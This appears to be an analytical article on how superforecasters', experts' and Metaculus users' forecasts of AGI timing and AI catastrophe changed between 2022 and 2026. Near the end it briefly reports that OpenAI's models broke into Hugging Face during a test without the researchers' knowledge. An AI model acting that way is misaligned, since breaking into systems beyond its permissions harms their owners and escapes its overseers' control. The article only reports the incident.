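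Superforecasters now expect AGI much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their timelines from LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it did.

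The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. For superforecasters, that implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (half of 80%). In 2022 they gave 20.5% by 2050, so their odds of AGI by mid-century have grown at least 2.6 times, although some of the increase may come from the new definition, which leaves out physical work. In the XPT, experts expected AGI much earlier than superforecasters did. That difference has disappeared, and on one measure it has reversed. METR, a research organisation, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

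The odds of AGI by mid-century rose by a factor of 2.6, while the superforecasters' odds of catastrophe by 2050 rose by a factor of only 1.2. This would be consistent with forecasters thinking AGI is coming sooner but seeing little danger in it, or becoming less worried about it for other reasons. News can also lower forecasts, as political attention to AI did for several worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

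Still, the panel's answers suggest that faster progress would make AGI more dangerous as well as earlier. Suppose the experts' 5% for catastrophe by 2100 came entirely from AGI, and AGI were equally dangerous whenever it arrived. They gave AGI an 80% chance, so if it were certain, the 5% would rise to 5/0.8, or about 6%. Yet they gave 10% under rapid progress, so they evidently thought early AGI would be more dangerous than late AGI. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 3%, against nearly 5% under rapid progress. These calculations are rough because they use medians from two surveys, but the written rationales support the conclusion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

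If so, the tournament's forecasting errors on AI should have raised the superforecasters' estimates of both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be, at least a little. Oddly, their forecast for 2100 has barely moved. Perhaps other news offset the effect, or the LEAP superforecasters would have given lower numbers in 2022 than the XPT superforecasters did.

### Have the groups moved closer?

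Superforecasters and experts look much closer on AI catastrophe than they did in 2022. The odds ratio between their medians has fallen from 6.3 to 2.1 for 2100, and from 35 to 3 for 2030. For 2100, about nine tenths of the narrowing, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the fall in the expert median from 12% to 5%, rather than from any rise among superforecasters. That fall may reflect recruitment more than experts changing their minds, because many of the XPT's experts had some contact with effective altruism, while LEAP set out to recruit economists, policy researchers and people from industry.

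Better evidence comes from a question that LEAP asked the same people twice, in summer 2025 and spring 2026. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between them halved in nine months, and here the superforecasters moved more. But the scale measures AI's importance, so a higher rating does not necessarily mean a higher risk of catastrophe.

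Superforecasters' and Metaculus users' forecasts of AI catastrophe have not converged since 2022. In summer 2022, the Metaculus figure in Astral Codex Ten was 6%, an odds ratio of 2.9 to the superforecasters' 2.13% in the XPT. By mid-2026, the Metaculus community's answers implied about 8.8%, an odds ratio of 3.9 to the superforecasters' new 2.4%. Both Metaculus figures are rough, so the ratio could easily be unchanged. Comparing the XPT figure with Metaculus's 2025 value of 9.5% gives a ratio of 4.8. Using forecasts from the same year closes only about an eighth to a third of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

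Without a new takeover forecast from Samotsvety, nobody can tell whether it and the superforecasters have moved closer together. If its members still put the probability of takeover at 25%, their odds have gone from 15 to 14 times the odds in the superforecasters' catastrophe forecast.

Even the 2026 survey is somewhat out of date. It closed on 10 June, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is one person's view, and it became news because the estimate was so high.

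AI systems made the more recent forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford 2026) reports that AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving Philip Tetlock, put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Those limits are compatible with the superforecasters' and experts' medians but contradict Hubinger's estimate. AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary short-run questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier. They have no more of a track record than anyone else on questions about the distant future.
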